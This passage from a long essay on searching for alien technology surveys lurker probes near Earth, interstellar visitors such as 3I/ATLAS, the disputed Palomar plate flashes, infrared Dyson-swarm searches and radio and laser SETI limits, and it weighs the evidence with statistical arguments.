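His own candidates, the co-orbital objects, also have a drawback, because their orbits are unstable over long periods. A study he cites puts the average stay at 330,000 years, so a lurker watching Earth from such objects since oxygen appeared would have had to change objects about 7,000 times. Orbits in the asteroid belt stay stable for far longer. Co-orbital objects therefore suit a recent visitor, or one that can travel between them, better than a lurker left on one of them billions of years ago.

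They are still cheap to check. Benford recommends measuring their colours, watching for sharp glints from flat metal, listening for transmissions and bouncing radar off them. He would also send any lurker a photograph of its hiding place to show that we had noticed it. When he wrote, astronomers knew little about these objects beyond their orbits. *Opportunities for Technosignature Science in the Planetary Science and Astrobiology Decadal Survey* (2022) reported that no planetary radar had yet targeted any of them.

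China's Tianwen-2 spacecraft has now reached Benford's favourite target, an asteroid called Kamoʻoalewa, which it photographed from about 20 kilometres away on 2 July 2026, according to International Business Times' *China's Tianwen-2 Probe Reaches Earth's Quasi-Moon Kamo'oalewa*. Kamoʻoalewa is one of eight known quasi-satellites, objects that stay close to Earth while they orbit the Sun, and it is between about 38 and 100 times as far from Earth as the Moon is, as Cameron (2026) explains in *Chinese spacecraft beams back first image of Earth's "mini moon"*.

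The object is only about 20 metres across, smaller than earlier estimates of 40 to 100, so its surface must reflect more light than astronomers had assumed. The scientists involved are choosing between two natural origins, a fragment of the Moon and an ordinary stony asteroid, and the reflectivity favours the asteroid. A shiny surface is also one of the things someone searching for lurkers might look for. Tianwen-2 is due to bring back a sample, which should settle what the object is made of but could not rule out a small machine buried inside.

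### Objects passing through

Astronomers have confirmed three objects from outside the Solar System. The first, ʻOumuamua, passed through in 2017. The astronomer Avi Loeb suggested it could be a spacecraft with a sail pushed by light, and others offered natural explanations. It left before astronomers could collect enough data to settle the argument. The second, Borisov, was plainly a comet.

The third, 3I/ATLAS, appeared in July 2025, when astronomers were better prepared. *Technosignature Searches of Interstellar Objects* (2025) found that observations strongly supported the conclusion that it was a comet. In *A Search for Radio Technosignatures from Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS*, Sheikh, Garcia Lopez and colleagues (2025) listened for signals with the Allen Telescope Array in California. In *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope*, Jacobson-Bell, Croft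 and colleagues (2025) observed it with a 100-metre dish on 18 December 2025, the day before it came closest to Earth. They could have detected a transmitter as weak as about 100 milliwatts, roughly the power of a home Wi-Fi router, but found none.

A dormant craft would have been silent too, but the orbit provides another clue. *Narrowband Radio Technosignature Search toward 3I/ATLAS with FAST* (2026), a report of a search with a Chinese telescope, gives the orbit an eccentricity of 6.14 and a closest distance to the Sun of 1.36 times Earth's. These figures imply that 3I/ATLAS was moving at about 58 kilometres per second before the Sun's gravity sped it up. That is 0.02% of light speed, slower than the 1979 rockets in Tipler's calculation. At that speed, a trip from even the nearest star would take about 22,000 years. Stars commonly drift past each other at tens of kilometres per second,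 so the speed is about what we would expect of a comet that another star had lost.

Three objects are too few for a reliable estimate of how common interstellar probes are. The Vera Rubin Observatory in Chile should find many more, and an artificial object would be easier to recognise among hundreds of natural ones.

### Flashes on old photographic plates

The most disputed evidence comes from the Palomar Observatory in California, which photographed the sky on glass plates between 1949 and 1958, mostly before the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, was launched in October 1957. A project led by the astronomer Beatriz Villarroel compared the plates with later images and found thousands of star-like spots that each appear on one plate and in no other image. One plate, from 12 April 1950, has nine of these spots close together. They are missing from plates taken half an hour earlier and six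 days later.

Nine distant stars would not flare and vanish together, so Villarroel and her co-workers suggest that some of the spots are brief glints of sunlight from flat, shiny objects in high orbit around Earth. They also report that spots were 45% more likely within a day of an atmospheric nuclear test. Their best evidence is a shortage of spots in the part of the sky where Earth's shadow would fall on objects about 42,000 kilometres away. The shadow would stop such objects from reflecting sunlight, but it would not affect the number of spots caused by dust on the plates.

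In January 2026, Watters, Dominé and colleagues challenged all of this in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*. They argue that nobody has shown any of the spots to be a real flash, and that many look just like faint stars, flaws in the emulsion or scanning errors. They attribute the link with nuclear tests to the telescope's schedule. If the telescope happened to be used more often around test dates, those dates would have more plates and therefore more spots of every kind. They found no shortage of spots in Earth's shadow in the most carefully filtered list. They also reviewed decades of attempts to find flashes of light from gamma-ray bursts on old plates, none of which produced a confident identification.

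Villarroel, Streblyanska and colleagues (2026) replied in *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*. They accept that up to two thirds of their 107,875 spots may be false, but say that random flaws should not favour one side of the shadow's edge. In the full sample, the shortage is 7.6 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. The filtered list has only 4,866 usable spots. Since significance grows with the square root of the sample, the same effect would there reach only

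7.6 × √(4,866 / 107,875) ≈ 1.6

standard deviations, which is too weak to detect reliably. They add that the filtered list covers the sky unevenly, enough to create a 17% excess in the shadow by itself.

This is a fair reply to the failure to find a shortage, but it does not establish that orbiting objects cause the shortage. The shortage's statistical significance depends heavily on the comparison. It is 22 standard deviations when measured against half the sky, and 7.6 after allowing for where the telescope pointed. When Villarroel and colleagues used only spots within 2 degrees of a plate's centre, to avoid flaws near the edges, it fell to 2.6. They attribute this drop to the smaller sample. By their own rule that significance scales with the square root of the sample size, only about 12% of the spots would then be in the central area, which covers about 35% of a plate. Real flashes should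 be spread fairly evenly, so this rough calculation suggests that many of the spots are flaws near the edges. If the number of flaws also varied from plate to plate, some of the shortage could come from which plates happened to cover the shadow.

*Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit* (2026) supports both of Villarroel's statistical results. A repeat analysis of the Palomar plates can catch calculation errors, but a hidden bias in the plates would affect it too.

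For Yang and Villarroel's *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (2026), staff at Caltech examined the original 1950 plate under magnification. All nine spots are on the plate, so the scanner did not create them. They are sharper and less elongated than the stars, which the air and the telescope's motion blurred during the 50-minute exposure. A flash lasting a second or less would look like that because it would be too brief to blur. A flaw in the emulsion would look the same, and the spots are in a corner of the plate, where flaws are common. The person who examined the plate thought the spots were flaws, but Yang and Villarroel conclude that microscopy cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

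Busko (2026), in *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, found a better test. In many telescopes, stars away from the centre of view appear stretched into small comet shapes, a distortion called coma. Light from a real flash passes through the same lenses and mirrors, so its image should be stretched too, but a flaw in the emulsion should not be. Busko found the distortion in the spots he examined, which is good evidence that light made at least some of them. He does not claim to know where the light came from.

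According to Yang and Villarroel, Busko's evidence includes plates from a German telescope with severe distortion, so it does not show that the nine Palomar spots are real. The spots are not elongated like the stars around them. If the optics stretched the stars, they should have stretched a flash too, and the spots are probably flaws. If telescope motion stretched the stars, a brief flash would not have been stretched, so the spots could still be real.

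Even if the flashes were real, they could have causes other than alien machines. A meteor heading straight towards the telescope can look like a point of light. If a large group of shiny objects had been in high orbits around Earth in the 1950s, most should still be there, because such orbits last a very long time. Benford observes that everything astronomers have seen in the orbits where satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation is human-made. Villarroel and colleagues reply that modern satellites and debris would make older objects hard to pick out.

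Old plates are unlikely to settle this because nobody has found a second plate of the same field, equally sensitive and exposed at the same moment. Yang and Villarroel propose photographing the sky from two stations 100 to 1,000 kilometres apart. A flaw would appear in only one station's images, while a real flash near Earth would appear in both, in slightly different positions against the stars. The difference in position would give its distance.

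## Evidence from other stars and galaxies

We might still detect machines that never came near Earth. Any machine that uses energy gives off heat, so a civilisation that had rebuilt many stars would glow in the infrared whether or not it wanted attention. Searching for radio and laser signals is a weaker test, because a machine can work for billions of years without sending any.

### Why large machines must glow

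A computer or a factory does not use energy up. It turns the energy into less useful forms, mostly heat, and has to get rid of that heat or it will eventually fail. Jason Wright and colleagues built a search on this principle, called G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies). In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, the series of papers that came out of it, they describe a civilisation with steady energy use by the balance

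α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight the civilisation collects, ε is the energy it gets from other sources, γ is the heat it gives off and ν is the energy it emits in other forms, such as radio beams. Each is expressed as a fraction of the available starlight. If ε and ν are small, γ approximately equals α, so we can estimate how much starlight the civilisation is using by measuring its heat.

A complete shell of collectors at a distance d from a star of luminosity L, radiating only outwards, settles at a temperature of

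T = (L / 4πσd²)^(1/4)

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in SI units. At Earth's distance from the Sun this is 394 K, and the shell would be brightest at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres, compared with 0.5 for the Sun. Astronomers therefore look for stars and galaxies that are too faint in visible light and too bright in the mid-infrared. Most recent searches use the all-sky maps that NASA's WISE telescope made in 2010. The main difficulty is dust, which also absorbs starlight and gives it off as infrared.

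### A hundred thousand galaxies

In the third paper of the G-HAT series, published in 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues used WISE to survey about 100,000 galaxies, roughly a thousand times as many as the only earlier search of this kind. No galaxy was turning more than 85% of its starlight into mid-infrared heat, and only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared that the share could exceed 50%. One of the 50 is Arp 220, a pair of merging galaxies full of dust and new stars. A galaxy whose stars had all been enclosed might look like a cloud of hydrogen with no visible stars. The researchers also checked clouds of this kind and detected no infrared from them.

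If the 100,000 galaxies are a fair sample, fewer than about one galaxy in 33,000 has a civilisation that uses over 85% of the galaxy's starlight. This limit doesn't rule out civilisations that use less, such as a third of their galaxy's starlight.

The fifth G-HAT paper, by Olivia Curtis and colleagues (2026), is much more sensitive but covers only 129 galaxies. The team modelled each galaxy's light from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared to estimate how much heat to expect from its stars, dust and central black hole. They tested the method by adding artificial swarms to the data, and could detect a swarm that used 4–5% of the starlight in old galaxies that form few new stars, or about 20% in dusty spirals like ours. None of the 129 galaxies needed a swarm to explain its light, so with 95% confidence fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms that use a quarter of their starlight.

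Curtis and colleagues also describe two studies by Brian Lacki. In 2016 he looked for galaxies hidden behind screens barely warmer than the background radiation from the Big Bang. He found none in a catalogue of about three million galaxies, but the result applies only to completely enclosed galaxies. In 2019 he pointed out that a few bright stars produce most of a galaxy's light, while small stars are far more numerous and last far longer. A civilisation seeking a long-lasting energy supply might enclose most of the stars in its galaxy and still take only a small share of the light.

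### Project Hephaistos

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University in Sweden, looks for swarms around individual stars in our galaxy. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) began with about 5 million stars within 1,000 light years. They kept the 320,000 that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres and compared them with 220,745 models of a star with a swarm. The model swarms had temperatures of 100 to 700 K and captured at least 10% of the star's light.

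About 11,000 stars fitted one of the models well. The team then removed stars that were in dusty nebulae, were only weakly detected, had images that merged with a neighbour's, or showed other signs of a natural cause. The seven that remained, labelled A to G, are all red dwarfs.

However, WISE's images are blurred, with a resolution of about 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so heat from a dusty galaxy far behind a star can seem to come from the star. Three of the seven, A, B and G, have radio sources close by, which is unusual for red dwarfs. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) used linked radio telescopes to examine the source near G. The source is a distant galaxy with an active black hole, more than 5 arcseconds from the star.

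In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked the other six candidates and three newer ones, H, I and J. They measured whether the infrared light was centred on the star and looked for faint neighbours in deeper images. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. Each star has a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond away that accounts for the extra infrared, and neither star shows any sign of excess heat of its own.

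| Candidate | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | Explained by background galaxies |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a background source |
| A | Suggestive evidence, from a nearby radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence |
| I | No obvious background source so far |

Candidate I is a weaker exception than it looks, because the archival check also found nothing suspicious about candidate D before Webb revealed a galaxy right beside it.

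The 2024 team estimated that chance alignments could explain only a few of their candidates. They multiplied the probability of an alignment, about one in 80,000, by the number of stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths. But some of those stars may have been detected only because a galaxy behind them added its light. Applying the same probability to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues consider this number too high, because many of the galaxies would have been conspicuous enough for the 2024 team to reject. Still, they think faint, dusty galaxies could explain all seven original candidates.

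### Radio limits

Most radio searches look for signals only a few hertz wide, because no known natural source emits signals that narrow. Astronomers express a transmitter's strength as the power it would need if it broadcast equally in all directions. A large dish concentrates its beam, so the real power can be far lower. The planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico had an equivalent power of 2.2 × 10¹³ watts but an actual power of about a million watts.

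In *The Robots are Coming*, Croft (2026) reports that Breakthrough Listen, the largest search so far, has found no alien technology. In *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*, Margot (2026) describes about 100 million candidate signals from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia, all of human origin. In *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025) reanalysed a Breakthrough Listen survey, using a model of the Galaxy to count the background stars in each field of view. *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) describes a low-frequency search of the whole visible sky. *Dual-Backend Multibeam Position Switching Targeted SETI Observations toward Nearby Active Planet-Hosting Systems* (2025) reports a much deeper search of seven nearby stars with FAST, a giant radio telescope in China.

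| Search | Equivalent power excluded | Distance | Stars that could have such a transmitter, if it is always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margot | above 5 × 10¹⁶ W | 20,000 light years | fewer than 1 in 16,000 |
| Mason and colleagues | above 5 × 10¹⁶ W | 8,000 light years | fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| OVRO-LWA | above 1.2 × 10¹⁴ W | 33 light years | none detected |
| OVRO-LWA | above 1.2 × 10¹⁸ W | 3,300 light years | none detected |
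| FAST | above 4 × 10⁸ W | seven nearby stars | none detected |

The words "always on" matter a great deal. If a search of n stars finds nothing, the highest share that could have a transmitter, at 95% confidence, is

f = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (ηD)

where η is the chance that the software recognises a signal and D is the duty cycle, the fraction of the time that the transmitter points at us. If D is 1%, Margot's limit weakens from one star in 16,000 to one in 160. If D is about half an hour a year, every star could have such a transmitter. A sender short of energy would have good reason to transmit rarely and in a narrow beam, and *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) notes that sky surveys are unlikely to catch such signals by chance. That survey instead looks directly away from the Sun, towards places from which Earth appears to cross the Sun's face. A sender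 there might choose the same moment to transmit.

The value of η matters too. Signals from a transmitter on a rotating planet drift in frequency. Margot found that a widely used analysis method would recover only 6–25% of signals with moderate to fast drifts. The limit from Mason and colleagues applies only to signals with almost no drift.

All these searches could miss a civilisation like ours, whose transmissions increasingly spread over wide bands. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for steady broadband emission from stars within 326 light years. He found 51 close matches between stars and radio sources. Fifty are known natural emitters, and the other source is not at the star's position. For a typical star, the search could detect emission only above 4 × 10⁸ watts per hertz. Earth leaks about 400 watts per hertz. A civilisation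 that used as much power as all the sunlight falling on its planet might leak 400,000, which is still 1,000 times too faint for Croft's search to detect.

### Laser limits

A laser's light covers such a narrow range of colours that it can outshine a star at one wavelength. According to *Earth Detecting Earth* (2025), human technology could already produce laser pulses much brighter than the Sun, although we do not regularly send them into space.

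*A 2821 Star Optical SETI Survey using ESO HARPS archival data* (Fields and Goodman, 2025) searched one archived spectrum for each of 2,821 stars. The search program flagged 285 narrow spikes, and Fields and Goodman traced nearly all of them to causes such as cosmic rays, the stars themselves or the instrument's lamp. Three spikes, from two red dwarfs and a red giant, remain unexplained. None of the three has reappeared at the same wavelength, and the stars could have produced them naturally.

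From one of these stars, 50 light years away, a 700-watt laser shining through a 10-metre telescope would be enough to produce the spike if it stayed on throughout the 15-minute exposure. A laser that was on for only 1% of that time would need 70,000 watts. By the time it reached us, the beam would be less than half as wide as the distance between Earth and the Sun, so the sender would have to aim at Earth itself. One exposure per star therefore tells us little about lasers that point here only occasionally.

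Brief flashes are harder to recognise. *The Interstellar Laser Beacons Hypothesis and the Cosmic Lighthouses Project* (2026) points out that nearly all sky surveys miss pulses shorter than a second, because long exposures blend them into what looks like a faint, steady source. A strong enough pulse can still appear in a star's spectrum. For example, *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that a 60-megawatt laser about 100 light years away would be detectable even if it fired for only a second.

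### What the searches exclude

These results count most against loud expansion. If civilisations commonly rebuilt whole galaxies, some of the 100,000 that Griffith and colleagues surveyed should glow with waste heat. Curtis and colleagues add that even slow settlers would fill a galaxy in a small part of its lifetime, so we should rarely see one that is only partly settled. The grabby aliens model is still consistent with the results, because it places the nearest expanding civilisation much farther away and has most frontiers moving too fast for us to see them long before they arrive.

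The limits within our own galaxy are looser. Before the 2024 search, the Hephaistos team calculated that, in the best case, at most about one star in 100,000 has a swarm, which would still allow 3 million swarms in the Milky Way.

The surveys also count against the idea that our galaxy is a nature preserve surrounded by galaxies that machines have rebuilt. The preserve's keepers would have no need to leave other galaxies looking natural unless they were hiding from us. To hide, they would have had to hold back in some 100,000 galaxies or alter the light that reaches us from all of them. A preserve whose keepers use little energy anywhere is still possible.

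Searches so far place almost no limits on quiet machines. If every star in the Milky Way had a one-kilowatt probe, the probes would together give off 3 × 10¹⁴ watts, less than a five-hundredth of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Curtis and colleagues imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method on the Sun's surroundings. The astronomer could be confident of detecting us only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light years. Machines could take 1% of the light of every star in a spiral galaxy without standing out from the galaxy's dust.

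The cold computers that Ćirković and Bradbury proposed in the outer Galaxy would also escape detection by WISE. At 3.5 K their heat would peak at a wavelength of about 0.8 millimetres, far beyond WISE's range, and a square kilometre of radiator would shed only about five watts to the cosmic background. Shedding the Sun's whole output at that temperature would require a sphere about a quarter of a light year in radius. A cold civilisation would therefore probably use much less power than a star provides, making it even harder to find.

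Radio silence does little to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. We would expect it if civilisations were hiding from hunters, if they were carefully concealing themselves from us as in the zoo hypothesis, if machines had nothing to say to us, or if the Galaxy were empty.

### Patterns among living planets

Better evidence might come from patterns across many planetary systems.

| Pattern | Behaviour that would produce it | Other possible causes |
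|---|---|---|
| Intact living planets beside heavily mined neighbours | Preservation, or no interest in life | The living planet is the builders' home |
| Fewer living planets than usual in mined systems | Use as raw material | Machines prefer systems without life |
| Planets whose life has recently ended | Destruction by berserkers | Impacts, flares or a natural change of climate |
| Many living planets but no technology | A zoo, hiding or quiet machines | Technology rarely evolves |

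Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, argues that technology in a system with no sign of life would be the best evidence of a machine civilisation. Even then, living beings elsewhere might control the machines. Mined systems that still contain living planets would be more informative about how machines treat life. If one ordinary system in ten had a living planet, astronomers would need to find 29 mined systems, all without living planets, before the probability of that happening by chance fell below the usual 5% threshold. They have not yet found any mined systems.

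A planet whose life had just ended would be hard to find. Methane would disappear from air like Earth's within decades, but oxygen might last a few million years. Suppose something sterilises living planets 0.4 times per billion years, the most that Tegmark and Bostrom's argument from Earth's age allows, and the oxygen lasts 3 million years. About one planet in 800 would be in this state. A single case would prove little, because natural events can also sterilise a planet. Several such planets in the same region, around stars of different ages and types, would be much harder to explain naturally.

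The last pattern is the basis of the fifty-year test that Crawford and Schulze-Makuch proposed for the zoo hypothesis.

### Which telescopes could look

The Webb telescope can already study the atmospheres of some rocky planets around small stars. The Extremely Large Telescope in Chile, due to start work around 2030, should do the same for a few more nearby planets. NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, planned for the 2040s, is the first telescope designed to look for signs of life on a substantial number of Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars, with a usual goal of about 25. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2025) predicts that planets where the observatory finds promising signs will become prime targets for radio searches.

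If a survey of 25 planets found no life, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of such planets have detectable life. A sample this size could show whether life is common, but it is far too small to reveal a one-in-800 pattern.

Finding mined systems requires sharper infrared maps. Zackrisson and colleagues mention two space telescopes proposed for the 2030s. PRIMA could survey about a quarter of the sky with a resolution of about 5 arcseconds, and GREX-PLUS could reach 1–2 arcseconds at shorter wavelengths. PRIMA would also detect swarms colder than 150 K, though not computers at 3.5 K. Curtis and colleagues recommend looking at the outskirts of old, quiet galaxies, where there is little dust that could be mistaken for waste heat.

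### If simple life turns up elsewhere

If we found life on one of the 25 planets, and it had begun independently of ours, the true share of such planets with life could still be as low as 0.1%. But the Galaxy probably has billions of Earth-sized planets at suitable distances from their stars, so even that would mean millions of living planets.

The rarity of life could then no longer explain the silence, so every other explanation would become more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that we had given these probabilities beforehand.

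| Why we see nobody | Before the discovery | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Life rarely begins | 50% | 0% |
| Life begins but rarely develops technology | 25% | 50% |
| Civilisations die before they spread | 10% | 20% |
| Others exist but are hidden or restrained | 15% | 30% |

The discovery would double each of the last three without favouring any of them. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord took comfort from the silence because they could attribute it mostly to the rarity of life, and the discovery would remove much of that comfort. Microbes on Mars would be weaker evidence than life around another star, because rocks blasted off by impacts can carry microbes between Mars and Earth, so life on both planets might have a single origin.

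Living planets around other stars would also tell us about destroyers in a way that Earth cannot, because we would be here whether or not life had survived on them. If 5 of 25 planets, each 4 billion years old, still had life, then the average rate r at which something sterilises such planets would satisfy

e^(−4r) ≥ 5/25, so r ≤ 0.4

per billion years, even if life had begun on all 25. With so few planets the figure would be rough. It would also apply only to destroyers that strike planets one at a time, because machines that took whole regions would have taken Earth along with its neighbours.
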